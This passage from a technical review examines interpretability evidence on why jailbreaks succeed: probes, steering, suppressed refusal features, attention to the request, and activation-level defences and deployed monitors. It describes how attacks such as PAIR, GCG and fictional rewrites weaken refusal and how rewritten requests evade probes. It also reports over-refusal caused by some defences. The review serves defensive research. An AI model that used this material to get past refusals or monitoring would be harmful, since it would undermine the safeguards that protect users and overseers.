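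Scores on MMLU, a test of general ability, all stayed within two percentage points of the original model's, but the researchers had chosen the steering settings to keep this loss small. MMLU also doesn't measure over-refusal. In the workshop version, Gemma steered with the MLP probe answered 6% of harmful requests and answered harmless requests 10.2 times as often, which implies that it answered only about 60% of them. So the steering probably caused some over-refusal, unless Gemma already refused many harmless requests without steering.

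The interventions show that the probes detect something that can affect whether a model complies. They are weaker evidence about why jailbreaks work, because the steered prompts contained no jailbreaks. The comparison also lacks a control that applies a random change of the same size.

### What it means for a property to be encoded non-linearly

A property is linearly encoded if a linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of activations to a threshold, can detect it. Kirch and colleagues conclude that the features behind successful jailbreaks are encoded non-linearly.

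A simple example is a model that answers a harmful request if the prompt contains either a persona or a cipher but not both, perhaps because the combination is too confusing. Let a be 1 if there is a persona and b be 1 if there is a cipher, with each 0 otherwise. The successes are at (a, b) = (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the failures are at (0, 0) and (1, 1).

No linear probe can classify all four points correctly. A probe labels (1, 0) and (0, 1) as successes only if the weights on a and b each exceed the threshold, and it labels (0, 0) as a failure only if the threshold is at least zero. The sum of the weights then also exceeds the threshold, so the probe wrongly labels (1, 1) as a success.

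An MLP with two hidden units can solve the problem by computing

score = ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The score is 1 for both successes and 0 for both failures.

In this example, the right steering direction depends on the starting point. Increasing a turns the failure at (0, 0) into a success, but fixing the failure at (1, 1) requires a decrease, so no single vector can do both. An MLP's gradient changes with the activation, so it can give a different direction at each starting point.

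In the main experiment, MLP probes steered better than linear ones, as expected if jailbreak success is encoded non-linearly, but there are other possible explanations. The linear method changed every activation by the same amount, while the MLP method adapted the change to reach a target score. The MLP method may have worked better because it adjusted the strength of the change, and not because it found a better direction. Applying the same stepwise procedure to a linear probe would separate these explanations, because the strength would vary while the direction stayed fixed along the probe's weight vector, w. The researchers also tried more settings for the MLP probes (24 combinations) than for the linear ones (five strengths in each direction).

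Other results in the paper don't clearly favour a non-linear encoding. On known attacks, linear probes were at least as accurate as MLPs. When probes trained on one layer were tested on others, the MLPs' mean accuracy was only 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points higher. When steering used probes trained on a single layer and MMLU scores were allowed to change, the linear probes had the larger effect, raising the share of harmful requests answered to 33.4% and lowering it to 13.2%, compared with 22.0% and 16.2% for the MLPs.

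The interventions show that one adaptive method worked better than a fixed vector in the main experiment, but they don't establish that jailbreak success is encoded non-linearly.

### Why probes and steering seem to disagree

Kirch and colleagues interpret the poor transfer as evidence that different attacks exploit different features. But Ball and colleagues found that subtracting one attack's vector usually stopped other attacks too, and inferred that the attacks share a mechanism.

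Both sets of results could be right if each attack has its own distinct effect and also reduces refusal. In the earlier three-axis example, a probe could rely mainly on the axes that differ between attacks, while steering works through the refusal axis.

A probe learns to rely on the attack-specific part of the activations whenever some attacks in its training data succeed more often than others. If personas usually succeed and demands for a rigid format usually fail, the probe will learn a positive weight for signs of a persona and a negative weight for signs of a rigid format. The negative weight may then lead it to predict failure for a held-out attack that succeeds by asking for a table. Steering doesn't depend on these weights. Subtracting a persona's vector from the same prompt's activations still restores some refusal, and later layers can respond to that refusal regardless of the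 vector's other effects.

The studies also compare different groups of prompts. Ball and colleagues compared prompts with and without a jailbreak, so their vectors include anything that jailbreaks have in common, whether they succeed or fail. A probe that separates successful jailbreaks from failed ones can't use a change that occurs equally in both. Such a change could weaken refusal in every case without being enough to make the jailbreak succeed.

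An experiment could test this explanation by using both methods on the same model, prompts and token position. It would include equal numbers of successes and failures for each attack, so that recognising the attack doesn't help predict the outcome. The researchers would extract a refusal direction from plain requests, then train one probe on only each activation's projection onto that direction and another on the activation after directional ablation removes the projection. They would compare the probes by AUC on held-out attacks, since AUC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

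If the explanation is right, the refusal-only probe should transfer to held-out attacks, while the probe without refusal should work mainly on known ones. The researchers would also subtract each attack's vector from successful jailbreaks of other types, once with the vector's refusal component and once without it. The vectors should stop far fewer jailbreaks when that component is removed.

If the refusal-only probe failed to transfer but steering still worked, steering might be making the model refuse without reversing what the jailbreak had done. If the probe without refusal transferred well, the attacks would share something besides their effect on refusal.

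Ball and colleagues' residual vectors give the explanation some support, since most of them stopped far fewer jailbreaks than the full vectors did. But the residual vectors still had some effect, so the shared part may be larger than one refusal direction. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes can't detect.

### Telling jailbreaks from ordinary prompts

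A detector can also flag jailbreak prompts whether or not they succeed. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) tried to separate jailbreak prompts from harmless ones in eight models. Three were base models without instruction training, three were instruction-tuned, and one was an "abliterated" Llama 3.1 8B, a version with its refusals disabled. The eighth was Mamba, which processes text through a running state instead of attention.

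For each layer, they arranged the activations in a three-dimensional table, or *tensor*, with one dimension for the prompts, one for token positions and one for the entries of the activation. They then approximated it as a sum of 20 simple components:

X[n, t, j] ≈ a₁[n]b₁[t]c₁[j] + a₂[n]b₂[t]c₂[j] + … + a₂₀[n]b₂₀[t]c₂₀[j]

X[n, t, j] is entry j of the activation for token t of prompt n. Each component combines a pattern over prompts (a), one over token positions (b) and one over activation entries (c). A prompt's 20 values of a, one from each component, summarize it. For a prompt of 200 tokens and activations with 4,096 entries, they replace 819,200 numbers.

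Kadali and Papalexakis trained a small classifier on these descriptions for each layer, and did the same for the outputs of the attention heads. They measured detection with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × jailbreaks caught / (2 × jailbreaks caught + false alarms + jailbreaks missed)

A perfect detector scores 1. The reported scores are consistently high in all eight models, with the two kinds of prompt already separable in early layers.

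This signature probably has little to do with whether a jailbreak succeeds. Activations also separate the prompts in base models, which have no refusal training for an attack to overcome. Early layers mostly reflect the words and their immediate context, and persona prompts differ from ordinary questions in style and often in length, so the classifier may be detecting those differences. Running it on harmless requests in the same jailbreak templates would help test this. Kadali and Papalexakis caution that a layer's ability to separate the prompts doesn't show that the layer causes jailbreaks.

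They also tried to stop jailbreaks by skipping layers in the abliterated Llama model. At each layer, the classifiers estimated how likely the prompt was to be a jailbreak, and the model skipped every layer where the estimate exceeded 70%. This blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks, while 94 of 100 harmless prompts still received a proper answer. Skipping only the attention parts of those layers blocked 61 jailbreaks, and 92 harmless prompts still received a proper answer.

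These results are hard to interpret because truncated, repetitive or incoherent text counts as a blocked jailbreak. Skipping several layers could easily produce such text without affecting anything specific to jailbreaks. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen layers would show how much the choice of layers matters. The paper also gives no attack success rate for the same 100 jailbreaks without skipping, so some of the 78 might have failed anyway. The harmless answers may have stayed intact mainly because the classifiers rarely triggered on them, which would show that detection was accurate but not that skipping layers does no damage.

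Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked were personas or other forms of role-play. The test prompts came from the same public collection as the jailbreaks in the training data, and neither set included GCG or PAIR, so the results don't show how well the method handles new kinds of attack.

### Probes in deployed safeguards

AI developers have begun to use probes to detect misuse in their products. A probe needs little extra compute because it reads activations the model has already produced. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe reading every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

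Researchers at Anthropic trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe updates its score with every token, including those in the model's answer. During training, they averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one unusual token could not trigger a false alarm.

The probe's test set was about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who try to break a system to find its weaknesses, and none of the training data came from them. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the attack success rate was about 1.4%, nearly as low as with a classifier that needs much more compute. But the probe flagged a larger number of harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. The test is also easier than one with attack methods absent from the training data, because different red-teamers may use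 similar methods.

The probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the system that Anthropic built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier. The final decision depends on both scores. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

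In about 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one serious vulnerability, an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. They found 13 in 695,000 attempts on an earlier system without a probe. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 on average, and the chance of finding at most one would be about 12% if the attempts were independent. The improvement could therefore be partly luck.

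In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested probes more directly on attacks missing from the training data. They trained the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and used two sets of jailbreaks only for testing. One set applied publicly known jailbreak methods to harmful requests, and the other contained harmful requests that a language model had rewritten as stories.

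The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. Two of the probes are linear. One averages its scores over all tokens, and the other takes the highest value of a moving average. The third, which the researchers selected for further study, is non-linear and finds the highest-scoring short stretch of text.

| Detector | Public jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged |
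|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, overall average | 70.48% | 47.56% | 1.05% | 11.41% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 2.95% | 14.15% | 1.01% | 16.78% |
| Selected probe | 2.41% | 42.46% | 0.7% | 6.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.3% | 14.09% |

Two linear probes compute a weighted sum for each token, but the one that averages these sums over the whole text missed 70.48% of public jailbreaks, while the one that takes the highest moving average missed 2.95%. The first probe's poor result therefore doesn't mean that a non-linear encoding is needed. An overall average can hide a harmful request among the extra text that a jailbreak adds. Taking the highest moving average avoids this, but it made the probe far too sensitive in another test, where it flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

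The selected probe caught nearly all the public jailbreaks but missed over 40% of the rewritten attacks. This fits what Zhao and colleagues and Chua and colleagues found, that rewriting a request can make it look less harmful in the activations. The rewritten attacks were also hard to recognise from the text, since Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about a fifth of them.

These probes have an easier task than those of Kirch and colleagues because they need to detect a harmful topic, which many attacks share, and don't have to predict whether the model will refuse. Anthropic's probe also monitors the model's answer, where Chua and colleagues found that signs of harm return even when the prompt hid them.

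When misuse is rare, most of a probe's flags can be false alarms even if it flags few ordinary prompts. Suppose 100 of a million prompts ask for help with a cyberattack. The selected probe missed 8.58% of plain attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts, so it would catch about 91 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Only about 1.3% of its flags would be correct. This is one reason to send suspicious prompts to a second classifier instead of refusing them immediately. Kramár and colleagues found that passing 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Gemini alone, although the uncertainty was large.

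Attackers can still evade such detectors, and Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence.

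## Evidence from individual features and attention heads

A direction adds up the effects of many smaller parts. Writing an activation x as the sum of sparse features from the background section gives its projection onto a refusal direction r:

r·x ≈ r·b + a₁(r·f₁) + a₂(r·f₂) + …

Suppose that on a plain harmful request three features contribute 3, 2 and 1, and the constant term is zero, so the projection is 6. A jailbreak that lowers it to 3 could have removed the largest contribution, halved all three, or activated a fourth feature that contributes −3. Steering along r could restore refusal in all three cases, so it doesn't show which change occurred. Researchers therefore also study individual features and attention heads.

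Some of the features that make up a refusal direction may have little to do with the decision to refuse. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks a refusal direction into features for hedging, politeness, official language and apology, among others. Only one feature carried the direction's causal effect, by producing the word that opens a refusal. The study compares refusals with wrong answers, not with jailbroken answers.

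### Refusal features in successful jailbreaks

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that cause refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, they took the ten features closest to the refusal direction. They then estimated how much each feature affected the first word of the answer, such as the "I" that opens many refusals, and kept the 20 with the largest effect.

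Yeo and colleagues repeated the search for seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. They call these refusal features and the others harm features. Suppressing the harm features lowered the activation of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for random sets of features 100 times as large. The refusal features therefore depend partly on the harm features.

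To study jailbreaks, the researchers used harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection, that had been reworded to look harmless. About 70% succeeded on each model. GPT-4o rewrote each one as an openly harmful request, and the researchers kept the pairs in which the tested model refused the open version. The table shows how much less the features activated on the disguised request than on the open one.

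| Features | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks | Llama, successful attacks | Llama, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal features | 73% | 18% | 40% | 10% |
| Harm features | 49% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

The result in the top row follows partly from the method, because Yeo and colleagues chose the refusal features for their effect on whether the model refuses, then sorted the attacks by whether it refused. The harm features are more informative. They barely changed in Llama, which fits the earlier evidence that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In Gemma they fell by about half, mainly at the final template tokens, where signals of harm and refusal are hard to separate.

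A further test on Llama had a similar result. The researchers trained one probe on full activations and another on the refusal features alone, using ordinary harmful and harmless requests. The full-activation probe labelled 97% of successful jailbreaks as harmful, while the refusal-feature probe labelled only 34% as harmful. Most successful jailbreaks therefore still resembled harmful requests in their full activations, but their refusal features more often resembled those of harmless requests.

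GCG suffixes did not work on Gemma or Llama, so Yeo and colleagues used readable suffixes that present the request as fiction or satire. These lowered the activation of refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, a single word caused much of the drop, and suppressing the harm features after that word made little further difference. The word may have stopped the harm features from affecting the refusal features, or the refusal features may already have been too weakly active to fall much further.

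### Features that other features hold down

These measurements show that refusal features weaken, but they don't identify the cause. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) uses transcoders to investigate it. On any one prompt, about 99% of a transcoder's features are inactive. Some are inactive because nothing in the prompt drives them. Others would respond to the prompt if active features did not inhibit them. Swain and Dutta call these *suppressed* features, and those that refusal also depends on are suppressed safety features.

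Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector e, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the residual stream when active. The direct influence of an earlier feature s on a later feature f is

w = d(s)·e(f)

If w is negative, activating s lowers the input to f, so s is a suppressor of f. Swain and Dutta score each feature by multiplying three quantities:

score = drive × suppression × criticality

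- Drive is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the residual stream, averaged over refused prompts.
- Suppression is the sum, over all active suppressors, of the size of w times the suppressor's average activation.
- Criticality is the share of refused harmful prompts that the model answers when the feature is set to zero.

Drive and suppression are measured in standard deviations above or below the average for the model's validated features (those with a criticality above zero). In Qwen3 1.7B, for example, the top feature has a drive of 4.79, a suppression of 1.36 and a criticality of 0.65, which gives a score of about 4.24.

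The score multiplies drive, suppression and criticality, so it can be high when two of them are negative, even though it is meant to be high only when all three are high. For example, one feature in Gemma 3 4B has below-average drive (−0.72) and suppression (−0.68), but with a criticality of 0.72 it scores 0.35 and ranks fifth in the model.

The definition of drive is also a problem, because the residual stream already contains whatever the suppressors have written to it. If other parts of the model push a feature up by 10 and its suppressors push it down by 4, the measured drive is 6. The score therefore doesn't separate how strongly a prompt would activate the feature from how strongly other features suppress it.

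### Silencing one feature at a time

Swain and Dutta ran five models on 86,157 prompts from WildJailbreak. For each model, they selected 50 features that were consistently more active on refused prompts than on harmless ones. They then set each feature to zero while the model responded again to up to 100 harmful requests it had refused, and a language model judged the new responses.

| Model | Features that changed at least one refusal | Largest share of refusals changed by one feature |
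|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 39 of 50 | 82.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 50 of 50 | 79.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42 of 50 | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B (base model) | 47 of 50 | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (base model) | 50 of 50 | 73.3% |

Changing one refusal in 100 is a low threshold, because a small disturbance or a judging error could do it. Those causes are much less likely to explain the largest shares, though silencing random features would have given a useful comparison. When Swain and Dutta repeated the search on HarmBench, they found many of the same features, including 33 of the 39 in Gemma 3 4B.

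The results for the two base models mean less, because these models have not been trained to follow instructions or refuse. Swain and Dutta say that Gemma 2 2B "refuses" by changing the subject or repeating the request. In one of their examples, the model continues a request for classified documents as a news report about a vote in Congress. With a feature silenced, the report is about a subpoena instead. Neither answer reveals anything, even though Swain and Dutta picked their examples to show the largest changes.

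In Qwen3 8B, the decoder vectors of the highest-scoring features point away from the refusal direction and towards a jailbreak direction. It is unclear why silencing such features would stop the model from refusing. If the result is right, searches that start from features near the refusal direction, like the one by Yeo and colleagues, would miss these features.

### What rewriting attacks do to these features

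Swain and Dutta then used PAIR to rewrite refused requests until the model answered, typically by presenting them as fiction, documentation or education. They compared each feature's activation and suppression before and after the rewrite and reported ten features for each of the three instruction-tuned models.

The top feature in Qwen3 1.7B lost 80% of its activation, while its suppression quadrupled. In Qwen3 8B, the top two features lost 60% and 55% of their activation, and their suppression more than tripled. The effects were smaller in Gemma 3 4B, where the highest-scoring feature listed lost 33% of its activation and its suppression was 2.3 times as high.

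Across the three models, 20 of the 30 features lost activation, and suppression rose for 19 of those 20. Suppression rose for only two of the ten features that gained activation. This is a strong association, but the 30 features don't include some of the highest-scoring ones. The Gemma 3 4B list omits four features that score higher than any it includes, one of them at 9.80, and the Qwen3 1.7B list omits three high-scoring features. Only the Qwen3 8B list contains that model's ten highest-scoring features.

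In Gemma 3 4B, silencing the feature with the highest criticality changed 82.5% of refusals. Under PAIR attacks, that feature's activation rose by 16%, so PAIR can get past a model's refusal without weakening its most critical feature.

The measurements are also averages over all tokens in the prompt, so they depend on its length. Suppose a feature has an activation of 50 on five tokens of a ten-token request and zero elsewhere, for an average of 25. If a rewrite keeps those five tokens with the same activations but makes the prompt 50 tokens long, the average falls to 5, an 80% drop even though nothing has suppressed the feature. Length can't explain all the changes, since a third of the features gained activation, but comparing the same words before and after the rewrite would be more reliable.

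A similar problem affects the suppression measure. A feature for fiction may be active only on the words that set up a story. Because a transcoder feature writes only to the token where it is active, it can't directly lower a safety feature at a different token, yet the average counts it as suppression.

### Amplifying the suppression

Swain and Dutta tested causation by keeping the refused prompt unchanged and multiplying the activations of a safety feature's suppressors. They did this from the last prompt token onward, so the change also affected the answer. As a control, they multiplied the activations of an equal number of random active features from the same layers.

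| Change to the activations | Average change in the safety feature | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Suppressors × 2 | −24% | 9% |
| Suppressors × 4 | −35% | 18% |
| Suppressors × 8 | −42% | 29% |
| Random features × 8 | −6% | 5% |

This is the best evidence that suppression can cause compliance, because the prompt stays the same and the effect grows with the strength of the change. But eightfold amplification is stronger than the two- to fourfold rise in suppression that Swain and Dutta measured for their highest-scoring features under PAIR. Two- to fourfold amplification changed 9% to 18% of refusals, so suppression of one feature probably explains only part of why the rewritten prompts succeeded.

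The safety feature also fell less than simple addition would predict. Doubling the suppressors lowered it by 24%. Multiplying them by four adds three times as much extra suppression, which should lower it by about 72%, but the average drop was 35%. Other parts of the model may have compensated, or the suppressors may have silenced some safety features completely and barely affected others.

The suppressors could also cause compliance without acting through the safety feature. Amplifying a feature for fiction may lower a safety feature, but it may also directly make the model more likely to write a story. The random control doesn't rule this out, because random features are less likely to represent fiction. A better test would amplify the suppressors while holding the safety feature at its original level. If the model then refused again, the drop in the safety feature must have contributed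 to compliance.

### Why refusal is easier to break than to restore

Swain and Dutta tested whether suppressing a single feature explains jailbreaks in Gemma 2 2B. For 182 jailbroken prompts, they set a suppressed feature back to its level on the original, refused prompt. Refusal returned in only 27 cases (14.8%). Weakening the feature's suppressors raised its activation but did not reliably restore refusal either.

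Suppose a model refuses whenever the strengths of three safety features add up to at least 10, and each feature has a strength of 4 on a plain harmful request. The total is 12, so the model refuses. Silencing any one feature lowers the total to 8, and the model answers. A jailbreak that halves all three lowers the total to 6. Restoring one feature raises the total only to 8, so the model still answers. Restoring two raises it to 10, and the model refuses.

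Swain and Dutta interpret their results to mean that every feature in this example is necessary for refusal on the plain request, but none is sufficient to restore it during the jailbreak. A high criticality therefore doesn't mean that a feature could restore refusal on its own.

The restoration test is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the overall figure. Only three of the ten features tested had lower average activation on the jailbroken prompts, and restoring them brought back refusal 10%, 20% and 25% of the time. Two had the same average before and after the attack, so there was nothing to restore on the prompt. Five had become more active, so restoring them meant lowering their activation, and one of these had the highest success rate, at 30%. The test also used a base model, in which refusal is poorly defined.

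Other experiments also suggest that restoring refusal usually takes more than one feature. When Kumar and Ahuja chose changes separately for each jailbreak, they needed six on average. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) studies refusal by setting groups of features to zero, and Swain and Dutta cite it for the finding that dormant features become active when others are removed. Such backup features would make it harder to break refusal by silencing a single feature, so models may differ in how much they rely on each feature.

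Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, changed many features at once. They averaged each feature's activation over the words of a harmful request, and compared the average when the request stood alone with the average when it was inside a jailbreak. This avoids the length problem in Swain and Dutta's measurements, because the average excludes text outside the request.

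They then removed features that changed in more than 95% of the pairs, since these probably reflected the jailbreak's general format. They used a statistical test to find features that shifted consistently in one direction and ranked them by the size and consistency of the shift. They then steered the top features back towards their levels in the plain request. They learned these shifts from 2,020 pairs involving five jailbreak templates and tested the method on four models and 13 attacks, including PAIR.

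On all four models, steering these features balanced safety and general ability better than subtracting an ordinary difference in means. The advantage also held for attacks missing from the training data, including ones that rewrite the request. Effective protection often required changing tens to hundreds of features, far more than the six in Kumar and Ahuja's experiment. One reason may be that Assogba and colleagues made the same changes for every prompt.

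With fixed settings, the method is equivalent to adding a single vector to the activation, and the sparse features only help to choose that vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out either the word matching or the statistical selection worsened the balance between safety and usefulness. Leaving out both made the model safe but much less useful.

Assogba and colleagues argue from the transfer to new attacks that the features relate to how jailbreaks work and not just to their format. The matched words make this claim more plausible than for ordinary jailbreak vectors, but a vector could still transfer simply because it strengthens refusal. Stronger protection also made the models worse at following instructions, and the three measures of general ability don't include refusals of harmless requests.

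### Attention to the harmful request

A safety feature may also weaken because attention heads carry less information about the request to the position where the answer begins. Each head's attention weights over the available tokens add up to 1, so more attention to one part of the prompt leaves less for the rest. Arditi and colleagues found that one jailbreak suffix drew attention away from the harmful request in the heads that contributed most to refusal.

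Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured this more widely, across all heads and layers of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They defined the attention rate as

attention rate = attention to the request during the attack / attention to the request alone

In Gemma, the median attention rate at the last prompt token, just before the answer, fell from about 0.8 when GCG began to optimise the suffix to about 0.3 when it finished. The suffix stayed the same length throughout, so extra tokens alone can't explain this drop. Attention also fell significantly in the other three models.

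Hu and colleagues also studied AutoDAN, which refines a text template around the request, and many-shot jailbreaking, which places many example dialogues before it. They replaced smaller and smaller shares of the added text with the letter "x". As more of the original text remained, attacks succeeded more often and attention to the request fell. But ordinary text might draw more attention than a row of x's even if it had no effect on refusal. Replacing the added text with harmless text of the same length would be a better control.

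To reduce this effect, Hu and colleagues concentrated attention by dividing the scores that determine the attention weights by a number below 1. This increases the largest weights and reduces the smallest. Dividing by 0.5 is equivalent to squaring the weights and rescaling them to the same total, so weights of 0.6 for the request, 0.3 for the suffix and 0.1 for the template become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. But if the suffix starts at 0.6 and the request at 0.3, attention to the request falls to about 0.20.

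After the change, attack prompts that had all succeeded before still succeeded 28% of the time in Gemma, 47% in Llama, 53% in Qwen and 75% in Mistral, or 51% on average. Answers to ordinary requests became slightly worse, and their average win rate against an older model fell from 83.2% to 80.7%.

This is only weak evidence that the loss of attention caused the jailbreaks, because concentrating attention doesn't always restore it to the request. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it may instead focus the model on the surrounding text. In that case, the model misses the harmful request and gives an irrelevant answer, so the attack fails without a refusal.

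Stronger versions of two existing defences that alter the prompt, Token Highlighter and SmoothLLM, each raised the attention rate and lowered the attack success rate. Both changes could result from damage to the suffix, so this doesn't show that one caused the other. A more direct test would take the heads that contribute to refusal, restore only their attention weights on the request to the values they have without the suffix, and check whether the model refuses.

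### Tracing paths through the model

Circuit tracing follows influence from one part of a model to another. It produces an *attribution graph*, in which the points are active features and the arrows show how strongly each feature affects later ones. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) used such graphs. According to Yeo and colleagues, it also found that refusal features are most active on the template tokens before the answer. Swain and Dutta note that the paper doesn't explain why a refusal circuit fails to activate. A completely suppressed feature has no activation, so it is missing from the graph.

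Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, used graphs to compare 30 pairs of prompts in Llama 2 7B. Each pair consisted of a harmless request and an attack. The researchers calculated the weight of a path by multiplying the weights of its arrows. They took the 20 strongest paths on the harmless prompt and measured how much each changed under attack:

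rerouting = |path weight under attack − original path weight| / original path weight

For example, a path with two arrows weighted 0.5 and 0.4 has a weight of 0.2. If the attack lowers the second arrow's weight to 0.1, the path's weight falls to 0.05 and the rerouting is 0.75.

Average rerouting had a correlation of 0.46 with attack success. Three other measures, including the number of suppressed features, had no clear association with it. Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks route around safety mechanisms instead of switching them off.

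The sample is too small to support this. Only four of the 30 attacks succeeded, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.19 to 0.72. The p-value of 0.010 would rise to 0.04 after a standard correction for testing four measures. Two of the four successful answers begin in a way that could lead to a refusal, one of them with "As a responsible and ethical AI language". Wagle and colleagues say longer versions of the answers continue with technical content, but relabelling even one success as a failure could change the correlation considerably.

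All four successes were among 11 prompts that moved from a harmless topic to a harmful one through a linking idea. Their rerouting values were at least 0.88, while the seven failures had values of 0.67 or less, but Wagle and colleagues chose the dividing line after seeing the results. They ran 500 more pairs with unrelated topics, 42 of which succeeded. The two graphs in each pair shared almost no features, so the rerouting value was zero for every pair, and these pairs could not test the earlier result.

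Wagle and colleagues' results are compatible with Swain and Dutta's findings on suppression because the two studies make different comparisons. Swain and Dutta compare a refused harmful request with a successful rewrite of it. Wagle and colleagues start from a harmless request, which should activate safety features only weakly, leaving little for an attack to suppress. Their graphs also cover only early layers, while most of Swain and Dutta's safety features are in late ones.

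For each of the four successful attacks, Wagle and colleagues silenced the three features that the attack had activated most strongly. All four attacks still succeeded. These features made up only about 15% of the new activation, and a strongly active feature may have little effect on the answer. The result is consistent with distributed mechanisms, but it could also mean that the graph identified the wrong features.

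The transcoders are another source of doubt, because their features alone reproduce the model's behaviour poorly. Wagle and colleagues correct for this by adding back the part of each activation that the features miss. The average KL divergence from the model's original predictions was 0.0014 with this correction (0 means identical predictions) and 46.96 without it. The correction has no interpretable parts, so a graph can match the model's output closely while leaving out much of how the model produced it.

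Other dictionaries may be more accurate, but they can still miss or distort features. Yeo and colleagues used sparse autoencoders trained on base models to study chat models and found some of the selected features hard to interpret. Swain and Dutta acknowledge that errors in their transcoders could hide the suppressed features they are looking for. They also calculate links between features from fixed weights, and have checked the effects of those links only for the features in their amplification tests.

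## Defences that act on the signatures

A defence that changes a model's activations also tests whether a signature causes jailbreaks to succeed. If it does, reversing the signature should make held-out attacks fail without affecting harmless requests. But a defence can also lower the ASR by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, so over-refusal matters as much as the ASR. Some defences change the activations while the model runs, as Assogba and colleagues did with sparse features. Others train the model to produce different activations.

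### Steering only when a prompt looks harmful

Adding a refusal vector to every prompt makes a model refuse harmless requests too. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAST, a method that adds the vector only when the prompt resembles a harmful one. The refusal vector v is derived by contrasting typical openings of refusals with typical openings of compliant answers. The condition vector c, used to detect harmful prompts, is derived by contrasting 4,050 harmful prompts, drawn from 45 categories, with harmless instructions.

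CAST takes the activation x at one layer and computes a score s, the cosine similarity between x and the part of x that lies along c. This works out to

s = |c·x| / (|c| |x|)

CAST adds a multiple of v to the activations at several layers when the score s is above a threshold or, in some configurations, below it. The score ignores the sign of c·x, so opposite activations x and −x get the same score. An automated search picks the layer and threshold for this check. It also picks whether to steer above or below the threshold, because harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones in some layers.

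CAST does nothing against an attack that its check misses, and a false alarm makes the model refuse a harmless request. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the standard implementation runs the check only while the model processes the prompt, so it can't use the signs of harm that Chua and colleagues found reappearing during jailbroken answers.

False alarms can also be severe. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reported that CAST treated most mathematics questions as harmful in Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks fell to 0% in every model tested. When Chua and colleagues ran CAST on the same Llama model, the model's accuracy on one of these benchmarks, GSM8K, fell only from 74.4% to 58.0%, so the size of the problem seems to depend on how researchers set up the check.

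CAST gave little protection in these tests. It lowered the attack success rate from 65.5% to 48.8% for persuasive rewrites, but only from 35.0% to 34.3% for CodeAttack. The code disguise may hide the harm from CAST's check, which would explain the CodeAttack result, but success rates don't measure how often the check was triggered.

### Keeping activations within a normal range

In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared the activations that 32,507 prompts produced in Vicuna 7B. Harmful requests that did not get a harmful answer formed a cluster, and successful jailbreaks mostly lay outside it. They call the edge of this cluster the safety boundary, and their Activation Boundary Defense (ABD) tries to keep activations inside it.

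ABD doesn't check whether a prompt is harmful. At a few layers, it replaces entries x of the activation with

x′ = μ + α × tanh(β(x − μ))

where μ is the average entry for that layer and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. With μ = 0, α = 2 and β = 0.5, an entry of 0.5 becomes 0.49, while an entry of 6 becomes 1.99. ABD therefore acts strongly only on extreme entries. This holds only if α × β is close to 1, however. The values from which Gao and colleagues began their search for good settings, α = 1 and β = 0.5, would roughly halve small deviations from the average as well.

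The search scored settings higher if they made the model refuse harmful requests with a GCG suffix and if they used fewer layers. It mostly selected early and middle layers, which Gao and colleagues take as confirmation that jailbreaks act mainly in those layers. But the search started with layers 2 and 12 switched on, and these are the layers they list for Llama 2.

According to the paper's summary, ABD stops over 98% of attacks on average. The main results, from 50 harmful requests, differ greatly between models. The table gives the share of attacks stopped. The DeepInception attack nests the request inside layers of fiction.

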